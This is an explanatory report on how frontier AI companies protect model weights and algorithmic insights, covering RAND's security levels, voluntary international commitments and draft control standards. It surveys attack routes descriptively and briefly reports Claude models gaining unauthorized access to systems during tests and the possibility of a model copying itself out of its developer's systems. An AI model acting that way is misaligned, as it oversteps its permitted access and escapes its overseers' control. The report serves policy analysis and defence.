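# The Cybersecurity of AI Companies in International AI Governance

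## What AI companies have to protect, and how well they protect it

The cybersecurity of AI companies is the protection of their models, research and computers against theft and sabotage. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has several. For years this was a commercial matter, and the firms guarded their secrets much as other technology firms do. Governments became interested once models became good at tasks such as breaking into computer networks or helping with research on dangerous pathogens. Anyone who copies such a model's file also gets its capabilities, whatever country they are in. Since 2023 the subject has appeared in summit declarations, European law, American export rules and draft treaties.

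### What there is to steal or damage

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, the model weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips, until the function does well on its training material. The finished weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. To use the model, a computer loads them and runs the user's text through the arithmetic. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that underlies most later work on the subject, lists only two other things a thief would need. These are chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

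Training an AI model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are fragments of words, about four to every three words). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for nearly 12 trillion words. Training has since become much more expensive, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief who steals a trained model avoids that expense but still needs chips to run it, so a state with large data centers gains more from the same stolen model than a criminal group does.

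Stolen weights also come without most of the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model keeps it on its own servers, where it can screen questions and answers, keep logs and close accounts. Many of these safeguards are separate programs, which a thief who copies the weights does not get. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of an Anthropic document, Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5, which only invited organizations may use, have identical weights and differ only in their screening, so a thief who took Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove that habit. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could distribute the unrestricted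 version at scale.

How much a thief gains by stealing a model's weights depends on what the thief could get without stealing them. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, so those weights need no protection from theft. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers, to copy much of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* quotes Anthropic's description of illicit distillation as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities".

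These alternatives limit the value of a stolen file. *AI Security Priorities* says a theft could erase years of technological advantage, which looks high. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. According to rud.is, a freely available model, GLM 5.3, already equals Mythos 5. So a stolen model would probably be outdated within a year, but that is still long enough to do harm with it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 analysis of the companies' defenses, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

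Developers also have to protect their algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a company that kept three years of such progress to itself could match a rival's model with about a twentieth of the computation.

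Insights are harder to contain than model weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and limit how fast data may leave them, and because the files are so large, stealing them takes time and leaves traces. An insight may fit into a few lines of code. It exists in programs, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who work with it, and others can learn it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such human routes as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. Insights often leak without any skill on an attacker's part, because an employee says too much in a conference talk or over dinner.

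Sabotage is a separate danger. An intruder who can change files could tamper with training data or weights so that the model misbehaves in situations only the intruder knows about. Someone with physical access could damage a data center's chips, power supply or cooling. Organizations that invest heavily in security have suffered this sort of intrusion. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear program and Google among them, and *Wired* reported in 2010 that Google's intruders had been able to alter source code. But RAND's study covers only the theft of weights and expressly excludes the integrity and availability of models, so a good RAND rating is at best indirect evidence that a company's models are safe from tampering.

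### The five security levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Many are routine concerns for any security team, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and careless configuration. Others are espionage methods, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, placing an agent among the job applicants, tapping a line, or leaving behind a doctored USB cable, which costs $180 and gives full remote control of a device. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeovers.

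The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each class has all the abilities of those below it. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
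| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the target has low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
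| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, when they commit a dedicated team and immense resources to one target |

Roughly, SL1 to SL3 cover non-state attackers (criminals, terrorists, private spies, employees acting for themselves), and SL4 and SL5 cover state attackers (a government's intelligence or military service). RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attacks that level covers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of them.

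RAND illustrated the gap between the classes of attacker with one route, finding and exploiting a flaw in the specialized software on which a model runs. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of success, and the most sophisticated state more than 80 percent. These figures describe a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and they count any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success, so they are not estimates of the odds against OpenAI or Anthropic. The chance of success also rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about two times in three.

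The scores roughly mark the middle of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker classes of attacker, but they differed widely on what the strongest states can do, on espionage and physical entry, and most of all on a few exotic techniques, such as reading secrets from the stray signals that equipment gives off. RAND thinks its assessment may well understate the threat, since it can only include attack routes that somebody has noticed. Its evidence on the size of state programs also suggests this. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. China is not the only state in the top class, and RAND also cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

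Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes to stealing insights, again in nine groups, and proposed five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. These levels are meant to be used in addition to protecting the weights, because someone who has a model's weights can learn some of the developer's methods from them. A company could aim for different levels on the two scales, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

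The first two insight levels amount to good ordinary practice. The third adds formal classification of documents and a program to detect disloyal employees. From the fourth level on, the measures are closer to those of a weapons laboratory, with isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. The guiding principle throughout is compartmentalization, meaning that each person knows only part of the information. Researchers make progress largely by talking to one another, so the authors expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. They also doubt that companies could do all of this without government help.

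### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. On this evidence, the companies could probably stop attacks by most criminals, though perhaps not by the strongest gangs or their own employees, and could not count on stopping a capable state.

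Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council staff and has researched how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, supports the anonymous rating. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her telling the *Financial Times* that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Half a year earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed frontier companies in general at about SL3. Neither company contests the rating in the replies that ProtoThema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

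Anthropic had conceded the main point in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company grades its security on its own scale, and its current grade, ASL-3, covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced the measures in 2025, it described them as protection against non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's exact terms, which cover criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that attack broadly without a chosen target. The policy excludes sophisticated insiders and employees recruited by a state. The post argues that Anthropic probably does not meet even this standard.

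According to rud.is, Anthropic repeats the exclusion in the August report and adds that no frontier developer has adequate protection against states that combine unknown software flaws. The company lists ten controls that guard its weights, including a limit on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access. In the public version, it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. Readers can therefore tell that the controls have gaps but not where, which is a sensible precaution against attackers but unhelpful to anyone abroad who wants assurance.

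Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons. Its computing capacity is spreading over more providers, some with weaker security than others. Attackers benefit from better AI models faster than defenders do. And as developers check their customers more closely and make distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with extracting a model's abilities through ordinary access.

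OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their defenses. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* (2025) reported that OpenAI had restricted staff to projects they were cleared for, kept internal systems offline by default and made its data centers harder to enter. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model to January, partly to gain time to protect its weights, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur lists the accompanying measures: highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, more than 100 additional employees assigned to safety and security projects, and fixes for over 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Amodei regards that count as representative of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

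Rosen says that going further would require the companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material, all of which slows research. Amodei called a delay of six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months separate the leading American companies. A company that accepts such delays may fall behind one that does not, which is a reason to doubt that competition alone will produce SL4. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued in the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

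### Known thefts, leaks and break-ins

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared by an international group of experts, records no confirmed public case of the theft of a frontier model's weights up to December 2025. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. In both cases, the leak apparently came from someone the company had given access, so neither involved a break-in.

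In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, but not its model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, a powerful model the company had not yet announced, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

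The most serious episode came to light in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a shared platform and obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights or reach customer data or the company's core networks. None of these incidents required the skills in the upper half of RAND's scale, because a supplier's weak point and a wrong setting were enough.

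No confirmed theft of weights has come to light in 2026 either. ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, noted in its account of the December ratings that the *Financial Times* had offered no evidence of Chinese hackers stealing a model from either company. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals have not stolen weights, since they tend to sell or publish what they take. It is much weaker evidence about states. RAND points out that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

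An AI model can itself threaten security, either by breaking into computer systems or by working against the company from inside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises the possibility that a model in use inside a company might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

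### Why a theft in one country concerns the others

A stolen model works as well abroad as at home. If a criminal group took the weights of an American model, trained away its refusals and sold copies, banks in Korea and hospitals in Brazil would be as exposed as those in Texas, and their governments would have had no say in how the developer guarded the weights. Payments and diplomatic messages everywhere also depend on encryption. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although American officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. A thief who stole a model capable of such discoveries might repeat them. Theft by a state does a different kind of damage, because it gives a rival the lead that the victim's government was counting on, and *AI Security Priorities* warns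 that it could intensify the race between them. Nearly every state has reason to fear a criminal or terrorist with a frontier model, but a state that lags behind may see stealing one itself as a way to catch up.

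## Voluntary promises: Hiroshima, Seoul and the 2023 security guidelines

Governments began by asking AI companies for promises. Between July 2023 and May 2024 they produced four texts on developers' security, none legally binding. The first was a list of eight commitments that the White House agreed with seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the wording in the later texts comes from this list.

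### The American commitments of July 2023

The third commitment concerns model weights. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They will limit access to staff whose jobs require it, keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and run an insider threat detection program that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Because that program is measured against the company's own practice, a firm that protects its trade secrets poorly could run an equally poor program without breaking the commitment.

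Insiders are the only attackers mentioned in the text. However, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by the British AI policy research center GovAI, reports that the head of the National Security Agency and the American ambassador for cyberspace had both already warned that China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had also briefed the companies on such threats.

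The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September 2023 eight more companies joined, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeats the sentence on weights. For these firms, the promise covered only models more powerful than their own best model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was to check that they did.

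Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies kept the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on weight security, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent across all commitments but 17 percent on weight security, where eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

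A zero here means the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had never promised to publish any, and a firm has good reason not to reveal how it catches spies on its staff. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models and had little to guard. The 17 percent is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about defenses, but a promise offers a foreign government little reassurance if outsiders cannot see whether it has been kept.

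### The Hiroshima code

Along with the commitments, the White House announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued one in October 2023, under a process that Japan started as that year's chair. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, the sixth of which is to implement "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards".

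The Hiroshima code repeats the American passages on the secure environment and the insider program almost word for word and broadens the rest. It adds algorithms, servers and datasets to the weights as things to secure, and so covers algorithmic insights, which are absent from the American text. Companies should also manage software vulnerabilities and review their security regularly. But the list of assets opens with "may include", and the protection only has to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, as the company judges them. The code sets no security level or deadline, and insiders are the only attackers it mentions. It has no fixed list of signatories, so any organization may endorse it, and each country may apply it in its own way.

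The G7 governments went a step further than the White House on checking compliance by promising to work on monitoring tools. This led to a questionnaire on information security and other subjects, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD publishes the answers but does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

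The first round of reporting, which opened in February 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version to attract small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 companies have pledged to report. A larger pool makes comparison easier, but all the reports are companies' descriptions of themselves, and the newcomers probably have less that a foreign intelligence service would want.

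### The guidelines of 18 countries and the standard that followed

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The signatories were government agencies, not companies. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from 18 countries: the G7 members; seven others from Europe and the Pacific Rim, including Australia, Norway and South Korea; and Israel, Singapore, Chile and Nigeria. China, India and the Gulf states are not on the list. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and RAND contributed to the guidelines.

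NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. In a passage that Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) reproduces, the agencies explain that an attacker can copy a model by acquiring its weights or by querying it through the service that offers it, as distillation does. An attacker might also tamper with the model or its data. Besides ordinary good security, the agencies recommend controls on the query interface and cryptographic fingerprints of the weight files, made as soon as training ends, so that anyone who loads the model later can detect a change. The fingerprints go beyond the American commitments, which deal with the release of weights but not their alteration.

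CISA (2023) stressed, however, that the guidelines apply to all AI systems, "not just frontier models", so a maker of scheduling software gets the same advice as OpenAI. The main intended readers are firms that build products on models hosted by others. The agencies offer the advice "as is" and leave readers to weigh it against the threats they face. The guidelines include no required level of security, deadline or inspection.

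After the 2023 guidelines, Britain published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, and ETSI, a European standards organization, built a technical standard on it. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 guidelines among its references. A formal standard has a practical advantage over guidelines because customers can write it into contracts and auditors can test suppliers against it. But the code and the standard set a baseline for AI systems in general, far below the SL4 or SL5 that would stop a capable state.

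### Seoul: the first text with rivals on the same list

The companies made their next promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories from six countries. Nine are American. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The American firms Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions in February 2025.

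Weight security appears twice. The first mention is in a list of current best practices that the companies affirm, which includes the White House sentence on "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Zhipu thus agreed to the same wording that American companies had agreed with their government ten months before. The second mention is part of a new mechanism, under which each company is to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it will keep risks below them, for instance by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If it cannot keep them below the thresholds, it will not develop or deploy the model.

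The Seoul commitments are much stricter in form than any earlier promise, and they required companies to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. But the companies choose the thresholds, the tests and the security level themselves. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should then share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Under that arrangement, Zhipu would explain its security to Beijing and OpenAI would explain its own to Washington, and neither government would learn anything about the other's companies.

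### What the companies then wrote

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the resulting policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, and that all of these except Naver's cover weight security. The companies differ a good deal in what they say about the attacker.

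| Company | Security promised or recommended for more dangerous models |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that speed up AI research, SL4 for those that automate it |
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, but not against targeted state operations that use novel methods |
| Microsoft | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, with stricter measures at the highest risk |
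| xAI | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker |
| Magic | Theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states |
| G42 | From its second level upward, theft by any malicious group "highly unlikely", state-sponsored ones included |
| Meta | Protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia | Security practices such as access limits, with no class of attacker they must withstand |

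Only Google DeepMind states its goals in RAND's levels. G42 numbers its levels too, but its second level is supposed to stop state-sponsored thieves, while RAND's SL2 stops professional hackers making a moderate effort. Two companies that report "security level 2" could therefore mean very different things. Most of these measures also take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, and the company itself decides whether that has happened.

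There is little evidence that the companies carry out the policies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, rated the five leading Western developers in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). It rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI as in progress, and found the extent unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta. The top rating is based on the companies' own survey answers.

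Other signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have agreed to the commitments without publishing a framework: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), Inflection of the United States, Mistral of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM has only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

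Part of the explanation may be that several of these developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download the weights of Zhipu's GLM models, for example. The Seoul promise protects only unreleased weights, so a company can honor it and still publish a model's weights as soon as training ends. The commitments therefore limit the spread of a dangerous model only if its developer wants to keep it secret or if the developer's own risk threshold forbids the release.

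In December 2024 China's AI industry also adopted its own safety commitments, which include a general undertaking on infrastructure security. METR cites an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The article's title names DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, so the domestic text reached at least one leading developer that the international one had missed. The two texts are similar but do not create a shared standard, because neither side can check whether the other's companies keep their promises.

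The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the later Paris summit focused more on the promise of AI than on the dangers of frontier models, and that the future of the Seoul commitments had become an open question. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists India as the host of the next summit in February 2026. METR still measures companies against the Seoul text in its list.

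### How Anthropic loosened its promise

A voluntary promise is tested most clearly when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer contains that language. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that RAND's SL4, formerly the standard for a future class of more capable models, now appears only among recommendations for the whole industry.

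Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build expensive defenses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests had often failed to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had also turned against regulation. For SL5, the highest security level, the company cites RAND's judgement that it is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

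Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could substitute for the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as its current ASL-3 measures. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but states that it cannot commit to this alone. Google DeepMind had already attached a similar condition to its own SL4 recommendation, writing that the field as a whole must adopt it.

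How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. The old policy had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and it never clearly defined the security required at the next level. Anthropic kept the protections already in place and promised to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to think that admitting such limits was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They still worry that firms that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken those policies without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

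The argument from competition applies less to security than to a pause in development. A company that stops training takes the loss itself while everyone shares the benefit, whereas a company that guards its weights also protects its own lead. But the public benefit depends on the least secure developer at the frontier. If a rival protects an equally capable model only to SL2, a thief will take that one, and Anthropic's spending on SL4 will have done little for anyone else.

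The July version recommends security that can hold off the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Under the policy, those inside the regime need not count as threats to one another's model weights. Applied to governments, this would mean that the United States and China could each spend less on keeping the other out if both trusted the same rules.

### What promises can and cannot do

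The most obvious advantage of voluntary measures is speed. Four texts appeared within ten months, and none needed a legislature's approval. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods and, as Wang and colleagues note, allow a common approach across countries with different legal systems. It is hard to imagine a binding instrument in 2024 that included Zhipu, G42 and OpenAI.

The promises also gave lawmakers wording and examples to draw on. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights", the phrase used in 2023. The European Union's code of practice, discussed in a later section, also draws on the companies' frameworks. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to develop stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. The company has an interest in saying so, but it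 admits in the same statement that other parts of the plan failed, which makes the claim easier to believe.

Yet more than three years after the White House commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed both the American and the Seoul texts, were still at or just below SL3, according to the *Financial Times*. Neither text required a higher level. Voluntary texts also carry no penalty, so a company can decline to sign, or it can sign, do little and still appear to have acted. Wang and colleagues add that even a willing company may struggle where a measure requires suppliers to change, because a promise by a few firms rarely changes a whole market. That applies to SL4, for which chipmakers and data center operators would have to alter their products. Competition also limits the setbacks a company will accept alone, which in the case of Anthropic's training delay came to six weeks.

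Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify them. Public verification is difficult for security, but they argue that companies could disclose more without weakening it. This is probably true of facts such as whether a company has an insider threat program. Checking more sensitive details would require confidential inspections. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the leading companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review does not test security by trying to steal the model weights.

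Experts working with Chinese companies have reached a similar view. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report from November with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, calls for joint verification so that outsiders can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. It assessed 24 countries and found most of them weak in this area. The contributors do not represent any government, and MiniMax is one of the Seoul signatories without a published framework. Chinese or American inspectors would also need a defined level to test against, and none of the four texts contains one.

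## A common yardstick: turning the RAND levels into a standard

The RAND levels come close to providing the defined level that the voluntary texts lack, but an auditor cannot test a company against them directly. Rating a company SL3 means predicting that it would probably stop a cybercrime syndicate, which an auditor cannot confirm by inspection. Inspection can show whether specific measures are in place, such as encrypting the weights or preventing any employee from copying them alone. Two recent documents translate levels into lists of such measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft for SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, covers SL3.

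### From an attacker to a list of controls

Both lists draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single safeguard that an organization must have in place. The catalogue has more than 1,000 of them, many with blanks for the organization to fill in. For instance, the control on dual authorization requires two people to approve certain commands, but the organization specifies which ones, so a hospital's list would differ from a bank's.

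Turning a level into a list of controls starts with specifying the attacker. The next steps are to work out which routes that attacker could realistically use, choose controls that block them, and set the details those controls leave open to suit AI companies. Assessors also need written procedures for testing each control, which NIST publishes in companion volumes. In May 2026, NIST finished new requirements for contractors whose sensitive data may attract state hackers and revised the matching assessment procedures, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*.

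To test dual authorization at an AI company, an assessor might ask one engineer to copy a weight file without a colleague's approval, see whether the system refuses, and then read the log of past approvals. Other controls are more complicated. The software company GitLab (2026) found that NIST's single control on managing user accounts covered at least six tasks with different owners, and that auditors tested each one separately. RAND's SL3 framework has 262 controls, so testing them all can take many more than 262 tests.

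### The SL3 framework

RAND chose its 262 controls to block 31 attack routes that it considers highly feasible for organized criminals and insiders. It expects a company to be able to implement the controls step by step within six to twelve months.

A separate RAND guide lists typical controls for model weights. Encrypting the weights means that someone who copies the file cannot read it without the key. Tying access to a person's role limits what a criminal can do with a stolen password, since most employees' accounts cannot open the weights. The guide also recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, so that a hacked laptop does not contain a copy. It recommends isolated storage as well, so that an intruder in the email system cannot reach the weights just by moving across the network.

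These measures are familiar, which helps explain the short timetable, but not all companies had adopted them. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines. She informally estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some were much further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic are now reportedly at or just below SL3, so meeting the framework would probably mean closing gaps and proving the result to an outsider. A developer still at SL1 would have far more to do.

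RAND's list of controls covers only model weights. RAND describes its parallel scale for algorithmic insights as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it has no list of controls to audit. A company could therefore pass an SL3 audit and still have its best training method stolen.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and that Thiergart helps lead. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and former government officials. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

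The attacker in this case is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To resist it, Thiergart and colleagues propose a computer network with no connection to the outside world. Only machines in "weight enclaves" within that network may handle the most sensitive weights directly. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, including the following.

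| Control | Requirement | Attack it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave | An intruder copying the weights over the network, even one nobody has noticed |
| Dual authorization | Two people approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted tier of staff | A bribed employee acting alone, or a thief with one person's credentials |
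| Mixed suppliers | Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers | A flaw or hidden backdoor in one maker's product |
| Shielded racks | Enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power | Spies reading secrets from the stray signals of the equipment |

The cap on outgoing data is the most distinctive of these, because it works even when every other defense has failed. Suppose the weights fill ten terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabit per second. Copying them would take about two and a half years. The same connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text every second, enough to copy a good deal of research. The method depends on the weights being much larger than the data that has to leave legitimately, as the paper acknowledges. It does not protect an insight that fits in a few lines of code.

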